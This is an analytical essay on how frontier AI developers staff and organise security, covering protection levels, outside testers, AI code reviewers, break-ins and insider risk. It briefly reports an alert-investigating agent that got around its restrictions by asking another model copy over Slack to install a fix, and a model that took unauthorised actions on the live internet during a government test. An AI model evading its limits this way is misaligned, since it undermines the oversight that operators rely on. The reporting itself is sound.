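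Such defaults replace a lot of repeated advice and review. But someone has to design them, and a mistake in a default spreads to every project that uses it. Clinton warns that the whole structure degrades if the instructions go out of date.

RAND and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, both want several independent layers of security. Independence matters because layers that share a weakness can fail together. Suppose each of three controls misses one attack in ten. If their failures are unrelated, one attack in 1,000 gets past all three. But if a shared weakness, such as a stolen administrator's password, disables all three in 1 per cent of attacks, about one in 91 gets through. Finding such weaknesses is a job for a senior engineer. In July's incidents, Anthropic had relied largely on a single layer, the configuration of the test environment.

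Restricting access to weights also does little to protect secrets kept elsewhere. In late October, the security start-up Cathedral Systems said it had got into Anthropic's systems and reached Slack channels where employees discussed sensitive details of models. It got in through other companies' software, according to KultureGeek's *OpenAI s'allie à d'anciens cyber-agents du DOGE pour renforcer sa sécurité*. Anthropic said that its weights and source code were safe, and described the exposed data as business contacts and basic account records. If Cathedral's account is right, the breach exposed algorithmic insights in employees' conversations even though the weights stayed protected.

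### Borrowed specialists

Cathedral is now working for OpenAI. Its researchers will use OpenAI's models to attack OpenAI's defences during the next sprint. A developer that brings in outsiders this way gets people who are good at breaking into AI companies without recruiting them, though someone inside still has to decide what they may attack.

Outside security engineers can pass on some of their expertise before they leave. The security company Trail of Bits looks for flaws in open-source software (code that anyone may use and inspect) as part of an OpenAI project. According to askhoma's *OpenAI Launches Full-Scale Effort to Patch Open-Source Bugs* (2026), the company's engineers spent about half their time finding bugs and the rest adapting AI agents to each project and teaching its maintainers to use them. An AI developer could ask its consultants to adapt agents and train staff in the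 same way, though it would need to keep someone who can tell when the agents stop working well.

When several developers depend on one contractor, its mistakes can affect all of them. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reported that the Israeli start-up Irregular was the testing firm involved in separate incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic has since asked outside testers who use models with reduced safeguards to check before every evaluation that the test environment has no internet access. It also asked them to have the model try to escape under close supervision before the real tests begin, and to monitor each run as it happens. Anthropic can't contract out the security work of writing these rules and checking that contractors follow them.

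Cloud providers take over some security work for the long term. They guard the buildings, maintain the machines and fix flaws in the software underneath their customers' systems, and they can spread the cost over thousands of customers. The customer remains responsible for who can log in, what each account may do and what its own code does. A spy with an engineer's working credentials doesn't need to get past the provider's guards. The provider's administrators are also insiders, whom the developer didn't choose and usually can't vet.

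Government agencies could provide classified warnings, background checks and testers who know how other states attack. But LawAI found that the US government lacks AI security specialists, and developers recruit from the agencies that would have to help them. Government testing can also go wrong. In August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that a Claude model had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its tests. Unlike Anthropic's contractor, the institute had deliberately given the model internet access.

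Borrowing security staff from outside firms works best when developers need them at different times. Suppose these firms employ 30 people who can imitate a state attacker, and five developers each want ten of them for two weeks every quarter. The developers need 100 person-weeks a quarter, and 30 people can supply 390. But if spies get into a program that all five developers use, the developers need 50 people on the same day, and only 30 exist. A developer can pay a firm in advance for priority, but the others then wait longer. Each developer should therefore borrow people for planned tests and employ at least a few who can manage the first days of an emergency.

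### AI systems that review code and investigate alerts

Clinton says Claude writes about 80 per cent of the code Anthropic adds to its codebase, and that engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Human reviewers couldn't read all of it, so Anthropic gave much of the checking to AI as well.

Before anyone writes code, an AI system compares a project's design with a catalogue of known attack techniques and suggests protections. Clinton says this saved most of the application-security team's time. If the system rates the project's risk as low enough, the project's own team may approve it.

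When an engineer or agent at Anthropic proposes a code change, several AI reviewers each check it for a narrow set of problems. The reviewers are separate so that they don't share the same blind spots and can catch each other's mistakes. Some parts of the codebase still need a person's approval for every change. In others, AI can approve changes, and people check a sample weighted towards the riskier ones. A new AI reviewer can only make suggestions at first, and the security team tests it by trying to get malicious changes past it.

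AI also investigates alerts. At Anthropic, an agent reads the logs, looks for the cause, and writes a report and sometimes a fix, which it isn't allowed to install. Brockman writes in *The Defender's Window* that AI examines almost all of OpenAI's security alerts before a person does. This replaces much of junior analysts' work and leaves senior analysts with the cases that require judgement.

Someone has to set limits on these agents, as an incident at Anthropic shows. After a model upgrade, the agent that investigates alerts got around its restrictions by asking another copy of Claude, which could write code, to install a fix. It made the request over Slack, and a human review step caught it. Clinton concluded that a company has to limit what an agent can reach, including other agents, rather than rely on the instructions it gives the agent. Anthropic now treats agents as a new kind of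 insider threat, so its investigators have to watch them too.

Both companies have published results, all of them self-reported, and both sell the AI systems concerned.

| Source | Measure | Result | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinton | Proposed code changes that get a substantive review comment | Up from 16% to 54% | How many serious flaws the reviewers miss |
| Clinton | Bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai that today's automated checks would have caught | About a third | How many new bugs get through |
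| OpenAI | Findings that duplicated another finding | 37% | How many of the rest mattered |
| OpenAI | Findings that agents could reproduce in a running system | 19.5% | Whether the rest were harmless or hard to test |
| OpenAI | False alarms left after that test | 0.81% | How many real flaws the agents never found |
| OpenAI | Fixes that engineers had to undo | 0.53% | Whether the other fixes reached every machine |

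The low rate of false alarms means engineers waste less time on flaws that don't exist. The rate of missed flaws matters more for protection against a state, and neither company has published one. OpenAI also found that some fixes engineers had accepted into the code were not running on its machines.

### More code and more findings

Eight times as much code can cancel out the benefit of better checking. Suppose the automated checks stop a third of the bugs that used to slip through, as they would have done for Anthropic's past incidents, and everything else stays the same. The number of bugs that get through is then

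8 × (1 − 1/3) ≈ 5.3

times the old number. To break even, each line of code would have to contain less than a fifth as many such bugs as before. That may be possible, since models now avoid many common mistakes. Clinton says fewer vulnerabilities reach the later testing stage, though those that do are among the hardest to find. He gives no count, and past incidents may be a poor sample of bugs in general.

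The effect on senior staff depends on how many cases reach them. Their weekly workload is

*V* × *e* × *t*,

where *V* is the number of cases, *e* is the share that someone passes up to a senior person, and *t* is the number of hours each one takes. The figures below are invented.

| Situation | Cases per week | Share passed up | Hours per case | Senior hours per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 100 | 20% | 0.5 | 10 |
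| Eight times the volume, same process | 800 | 20% | 0.5 | 80 |
| AI settles most cases | 800 | 2.5% | 0.5 | 10 |
| AI settles most cases and leaves the hardest | 800 | 2.5% | 1.5 | 30 |

In the last row, AI handles 97.5 per cent of the cases, but senior staff still have three times as much work as before. Without AI they would have eight times as much. Automation can therefore be essential without reducing the number of senior people a developer needs.

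By spring 2026, Anthropic's automated reviews of the environments where it trains its models were flagging faults faster than people could judge and fix them. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed real faults as false alarms. These faults were not security flaws, but a security analyst with hundreds of alerts to approve could make the same mistake.

Finding flaws is also getting easier more quickly than fixing them. OpenAI's *Daybreak securing the world* argues that patching is now the bottleneck. OpenAI reported that reviews of 41 open-source projects had found 858 issues and produced 263 patches, and that maintainers had accepted 143 of the patches. If each patch fixed one issue, the accepted patches covered no more than about a sixth of the issues. Some of the other patches may still have been waiting for review.

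In November, OpenAI presented GPT-6 Cyber, a new model for security work. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* relays a TechCrunch report that an effort to find and patch 948 potential flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, cost $1.2 million, or less than $1,300 per flaw. If each patch takes two hours to check, checking all 948 would take someone who understands the kernel about a year of full-time work. Engineers at OpenAI still review and test the fixes its patching agents prepare before adding them to the code, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s Daybreak brings AI agents to security testing and vulnerability fixes* (2026).

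The surge in findings may be temporary. Much of it comes from long-standing flaws in old code, and a developer has to fix each of those only once. If models then write new code with far fewer flaws, the workload could fall below its old level. Brockman also expects AI to help prove mathematically that software is secure, which could ease the shortage of formal-verification experts that SL5 creates. Someone would still have to decide what to prove, because a proof that only approved accounts can read the weights doesn't stop a spy who has an approved account.

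### Attackers use the same tools

Attackers are automating their work too, so automation may not reduce the need for experienced defenders. In July, three Hacktron researchers used an Anthropic model to break into OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts, and from there reached the company's shared code repository. The repository's size and complexity may once have put off intruders, but an AI agent can now search it for them.

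Defenders have two advantages. They can give an AI system their source code and network design, which an outside attacker first has to steal, and they can use the newest models before others get them. Brockman estimated that this early access gives them a lead of only a few months, because companies keep releasing capable models whose weights anyone can download. A state attacker who steals a newer model might not have to wait even that long. Some security researchers also told TechCrunch that OpenAI's limits on its defensive tools leave them worse off than attackers who remove the safeguards from downloadable models.

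AI probably makes the biggest difference against moderately skilled attackers, who look for a known flaw that nobody has fixed. Fixing thousands of these flaws also forces a state to use more expensive methods. The state can still bribe an employee or plant one. AI can flag the unusual downloads that follow, but a person has to interview the employee and decide whether he is a spy or has changed projects.

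AI could also help a team work out much faster how far a spy has got into a network, but someone still has to decide when to shut the spy out. Brockman wants people to stay responsible for decisions with the greatest impact, and this decision needs someone who has removed a state attacker from a network before.

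## Security staffing compared with the protection levels

Outsiders tend to judge a developer's defences by the size of its security team, although that count leaves out AI agents and borrowed testers. Most developers also make the team's size hard to find out. US rules require a listed company to disclose how many people it employs, but not how many of them work on security. A developer can also argue that details would help an attacker, though a headcount alone would help very little.

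### The published figures

On 20 May 2024, Anthropic wrote in *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* that around 8 per cent of its employees worked on "security-adjacent areas". It expected that share to grow as its models became more valuable to attackers. The Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, set out a series of increasing safety levels at the time, and Anthropic was preparing for the third, ASL-3.

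The other percentage is an estimate from the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in which the company expected ASL-3 security to take roughly 5 to 10 per cent of employees, including those in security-adjacent work. The estimate probably dates from October 2024, when version 2.0 took effect, because Anthropic (2026) describes the two revisions between then and May 2025 as minor. The main text of version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, does not specify a percentage of employees for security.

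The bottom of Anthropic's range matches the 5 per cent that RAND suggests for SL3, but the two figures may not be independent. Anthropic's policy cites RAND's study as guidance, and RAND had interviewed security staff at frontier companies.

The newest figure covers the whole company. The newsletter thezvi, in a close reading of Anthropic's prospectus, gives about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026. If the old range still applied, the security staff would number between

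5,300 × 0.05 = 265 and 5,300 × 0.10 = 530.

At the 2024 share of 8 per cent, the number would be 424. These figures all depend on an assumed share, and nobody has reported any of them as Anthropic's actual security headcount. The true number could be higher, since the company expected the share to grow, or lower, if it hired salespeople faster than security staff.

| Developer | Date | Figure | What it covers |
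|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2022 | Two people, both part-time | Security team |
| Anthropic | February 2024 | A few dozen people | Security team, with plans to double soon |
| Anthropic | May 2024 | About 8% of employees | Security-adjacent areas |
| Anthropic | May 2025 | 5–10% of employees | What the company expected ASL-3 to require |
| Anthropic | 30 September 2026 | About 5,300 people | All employees |
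| Anthropic | 2024 to mid-November 2026 | 56 people | Counter-intelligence hires, by Revelio's count |
| OpenAI | Probably 2023 | 770 people | All employees |
| OpenAI | 2025 to mid-November 2026 | 31 people | Counter-intelligence hires, by Revelio's count |
| OpenAI | 2026 | More than 250 people | Participants in a temporary security sprint |

The 56 that Revelio counted would make up 11 to 21 per cent of a security team of 265 to 530. That is a large share for one of a security department's eight trades, which adds to the doubts about what Revelio's figure covers.

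Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are hard to include in such a table because a security headcount for Google, Meta or xAI's parent company would mostly count people who protect things other than AI models. Google DeepMind can presumably draw on Google's security teams, Meta's security staff also protect its social networks, and xAI now belongs to a company that has rockets and satellites to protect. Their absence from the table doesn't mean that these developers have small security teams.

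### What the percentages can't settle

Anthropic didn't define "security-adjacent". The term could cover privacy lawyers, engineers who keep services running and the people who set up staff laptops. If half of the 424 people in the 8 per cent case did security-adjacent work, the security department itself would have 212. Temporary moves also make the count less certain. The roughly 150 product engineers whom Anthropic moved to security, reliability and privacy work in spring 2026 would equal almost 3 per cent of its September workforce.

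The percentages give an idea of how fast a growing developer has to recruit security staff. If Anthropic had 500 employees in May 2024 and 8 per cent of them, or 40, worked on security, it would have needed 384 more security staff by September 2026 to keep the same share. That is about 14 a month, plus replacements for anyone who left. If one in five were senior, Anthropic would have needed almost three senior hires a month.

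A company that fills posts at a steady rate always has some open. The number is

open posts = hires per month × months needed to fill each post.

If each senior post takes six months to fill, the developer in the example would have about 16 open at any time, even if it met its hiring target every month. The same posts staying open for much longer than six months would therefore be a better sign of a failed search than the number of advertisements, but a count on a single day can't show this.

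Another way to count a developer's security staff is to search professional-networking sites, but this misses some people and wrongly includes others. People from intelligence agencies often keep no public profile, because a spy looking for recruits would search there first. Some security engineers call themselves software engineers. The count may also include contractors who name the developer as their employer, former staff who haven't updated their profiles, and researchers who list "security" because they test whether models can hack, even though they don't defend the developer's systems.

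Suppose a developer has 300 security staff, of whom 90 have no profile on a professional networking site and 40 list a general job title. A search of the site finds the other 170, along with 60 contractors, former employees and researchers, so the team appears to have 230 people. The next year, the developer hires 50 more security staff but asks the whole team to remove their profiles, and the team appears to shrink. Workforce-data companies try to correct for missing profiles, but they can't easily do so when people are hiding on purpose.

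### What Anthropic claims to stop

Anthropic put ASL-3 into effect in May 2025, saying the standard was meant both to protect model weights from theft and to make models harder to misuse. The company had warned that it would change every part of employees' daily routines. By May 2025, the share of staff working on security had been within the expected range for at least a year, so the obstacle in 2024 was presumably unfinished work rather than too small a share.

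Anthropic's ASL-3 is easily confused with RAND's SL3 because the names are similar. Both are meant to stop organised criminals and corporate spies. ASL-3 also covers state programmes that attack many targets with broad methods, but it excludes those that target Anthropic specifically, for instance by using a new chain of exploits or recruiting an employee. It also excludes about ten non-state groups with a state's resources.

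RAND and Anthropic differ more in how they treat insiders. RAND's third attacker class includes an employee with legitimate access. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders under a state's control. On 14 May 2025, eight days before activating the standard, Anthropic changed a footnote to exclude all "sophisticated" insiders, a term that includes everyone who has, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. These are the employees best placed to steal a model. Anthropic called the revision minor and promised to keep strengthening its controls.

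ASL-3 is therefore weaker than SL3 on insiders, at least on paper. In practice, Anthropic may do more than it claims under the standard. Its October 2024 list of planned controls includes approval by several people before anyone can access the weights, fake weights that raise an alarm when an intruder touches them, and regular searches for hidden devices. The list also includes an in-house team with expertise in advanced persistent threats, insider risk, incident response and secure design, but doesn't specify the team's size.

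Anthropic's aim of reaching SL4 has become more conditional. Under its 2025 policy, a model that could dramatically speed up AI research would have needed at least ASL-4 security, which was meant to stop theft by states. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for the whole industry once models reach that capability, but the company says it can't commit to this alone. It argues that if one careful developer pauses, the least careful ones will set the pace of development. It still promises to delay its own models if it is clearly in the lead and can't make a strong case that the risk is contained.

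Anthropic recommends SL4 for AI that can automate the work of top research teams. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, updated on 19 October 2026, Anthropic (2026) calls it plausible that AI could do this as soon as early 2027. The company aims to harden its internal systems across the board by 1 July 2027. If both dates hold, the capability would arrive before Anthropic finishes this programme, which it doesn't describe as SL4.

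Another goal, due on 1 January 2027, is to record all critical AI development work and have AI search the records for theft, sabotage and misbehaving models. In August 2026, after-the-fact monitoring still didn't cover all employees or all use of sensitive computing clusters, according to the ai.rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

### Other developers and outside estimates

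OpenAI named no protection level in its reply to Reuters, carried by NDTV. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework recommended levels between SL2 and SL4, depending on how dangerous a model's capabilities were, but the company's own adoption depended partly on what other developers did. In its 2025 framework, xAI aimed to prevent a motivated non-state attacker from stealing critical model information. Meta promised to protect its riskiest models as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable, which doesn't set a specific level. Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta may have revised their aims since.

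Outside estimates of developers' security levels are rough. In May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most frontier developers were at the end of SL2 and moving toward a solid SL3, while a few advanced ones might have begun some SL4 work and some were much further behind. She said that nobody states these levels publicly, and that developers sometimes still kept model weights on researchers' own machines, including laptops.

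As co-leader of the SL5 Task Force, Thiergart talks to the developers' security staff, so she knows more than most outsiders. But her group exists to improve security, which gives her a reason to stress how far developers have to go. *Closing the AI Security Gap* also puts developers at roughly SL3. Neither estimate is an audit, and Thiergart's was almost a year and a half old by November 2026.

A single number also hides the weakest part of the defence. If a developer protects its networks, staff, buildings and suppliers at levels *l*₁ to *l*₄, an attacker who can choose his route faces roughly

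*L* = min(*l*₁, *l*₂, *l*₃, *l*₄).

A developer at SL4 for both networks and buildings, SL3 for staff and SL2 for suppliers averages 3.25, but a capable attacker would go through a supplier and face only SL2 protections. Describing a developer as "around SL3" is therefore unclear unless the description specifies whether that is the average or the minimum.

Anthropic accepts this reasoning and writes in its roadmap that security depends on the weakest link, but its hardening goal is to complete a "strong majority" of a list of improvements. If the list had 50 items and the company finished 45, the other five could still determine how hard it is to steal a model. That is a reason to judge the programme by which items remain. Anthropic redacts parts of the roadmap to avoid informing attackers, but it gives the full version to all full-time employees, so a foreign intelligence service with one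 source among several thousand people could probably read it.

### What the break-ins reveal

Successful intrusions are stronger evidence than estimates, because they show that some part of a developer's protection was weaker than the attacker. In the 2023 break-in at OpenAI, the hacker took details about its GPT-4 model. OpenAI said he reached only Slack channels open to the whole company, which limits what he could have seen but also means that any employee's account would have given him access to it. If executives were right that he was a private individual without state backing, an attacker with very modest means obtained technical information about the company's best model.

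Hacktron's intrusion in July 2026 is more relevant to current defences. Three researchers used a rival's AI model to reach some of OpenAI's internal systems, including its main code repository. In size, the team was closer to RAND's second class of attacker (one capable professional) than to its third (ten experienced professionals). But RAND defined those classes in 2024, and the AI model may have made each researcher as productive as several people were then, so a team of three may now be a stronger attacker. OpenAI thanked Hacktron for sharing its findings and said it had taken steps to reduce the risk of similar attacks.

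This suggests that in July 2026 OpenAI protected some of its code, and perhaps the algorithmic insights in it, less well than SL3 would require for weights. It doesn't show that OpenAI's weights are at SL2, because RAND's levels describe how well a developer protects weights, and OpenAI says the repository doesn't contain them.

Cathedral Systems' October 2026 claim that it broke into Anthropic is weaker evidence, because the two companies describe the exposed data differently. Cathedral's chief executive didn't respond to Reuters. If Cathedral did reach technical discussions on Slack, Anthropic had roughly the same weakness in 2026 as OpenAI had in 2023.

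Nobody has claimed to have taken weights in any of the three intrusions. Security start-ups have reason to publicise their successes and keep quiet about failed attempts, so these cases don't show how often such attacks work. A developer without a known intrusion may have good defences, or may have been breached by someone who hasn't disclosed it.

According to a court filing in the recording-device case at OpenAI, Abdulrahman Alfozan used an AI tool for OpenAI employees to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and to learn who was likely to meet Saudi ministers. He has pleaded not guilty. Whatever the trial establishes, a tool that lets any employee search a company's documents increases the harm one dishonest employee can do, and limiting what the tool may search reduces that risk more than adding investigators does.

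### Why more staff need not mean more protection

Security departments grow with the rest of the company, so a larger one may not protect the model weights much better. Suppose a developer with 2,000 employees has 160 security staff, 40 of whom protect the weights. It then doubles in size as it launches new products and opens offices abroad. Security still makes up 8 per cent of its staff, now 320 people, but most of the additional 160 vet customers' data flows, guard reception desks and secure the new products. If only five join the weights team, the weights are hardly safer.

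A developer may need more staff just to stay at the same protection level. In October 2026 Anthropic added goals for guarding data centres and securing the machines in them, because it is building more of its own facilities and renting more hardware that doesn't come with a cloud provider's software. Anthropic's staff will now have to do work that its providers used to do.

For now, much of the protection for Claude's weights comes from people Anthropic doesn't employ. Anthropic has committed $111 billion to cloud contracts with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $31 billion with Microsoft, according to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes. Those companies' guards and hardware engineers help protect the weights. The US government also contributes. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists models for national-security customers that run in Amazon's clouds for Secret and Top Secret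 work, where every user needs a clearance. Those copies may have better physical protection than any building Anthropic controls, without using any of its security staff.

Each defender's workload also changes. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) reports that the average Anthropic engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If the company kept the same number of security staff per engineer, each would be responsible for 45 times as much new code. Even if AI reviewers handled 95 per cent of it, people would still have more than twice as much to check as before. The same 8 per cent could therefore provide much less cover than in 2024.

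Seniority matters more than any of these totals. With 265 security staff, the low end of the conditional range, Anthropic would have more than twice the 100 people that RAND suggests as a minimum for SL4, yet it doesn't claim SL4. RAND also wants ten of those people to have experience of state operations, and a published total wouldn't show whether the company had them. A new security chief adds only one to the headcount, however much he changes. In November 2025, half a year after ASL-3 took effect, Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* listed Anthropic's new security chief, Vitaly Gudanets, among the company's recent arrivals.

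Large teams also carry a risk of their own, because defenders often have wide access. If each person with access has a probability *p* of working for a spy in a given year, and the cases are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* people does is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With *p* at 0.1 per cent, the chance is about 5 per cent for 50 people and 39 per cent for 500. A developer that hires 500 defenders can reduce the chance to 2 per cent by giving only 20 of them access to anything that would help a thief. The developer has to restrict access deliberately, and doing so makes the other 480 less useful in an emergency.

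At the top levels, infrastructure takes longer to put in place than staff. New recruits can't quickly change a chip design or turn an ordinary data centre into one with no outside connection. Thiergart called SL5 a massive infrastructure effort that would need cooperation between developers, cloud companies and government. She thought it depended on making systems radically simpler, and she wasn't sure a developer at SL5 could still run models for customers.

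According to Anthropic's roadmap, the company began a project in spring 2026 to study how extreme security would affect its research. In May it postponed the first phase from 15 May to 30 September so that it could use the resources to harden its systems more generally. It also doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments and used them mainly to measure how much productivity its researchers would lose. It planned to run some models in isolated environments in the near future, but had not put the same effort into physical security to match.

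The postponement is the clearest documented case of Anthropic having too few resources for two security projects at once. The roadmap doesn't say whether the missing resource was senior engineers, computing power or managers' attention. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that the company delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, which may have been about the model's own behaviour as much as theft. Either way, the delay suggests that Anthropic's protections, as well as its computing power, were by then limiting how fast it could build models.
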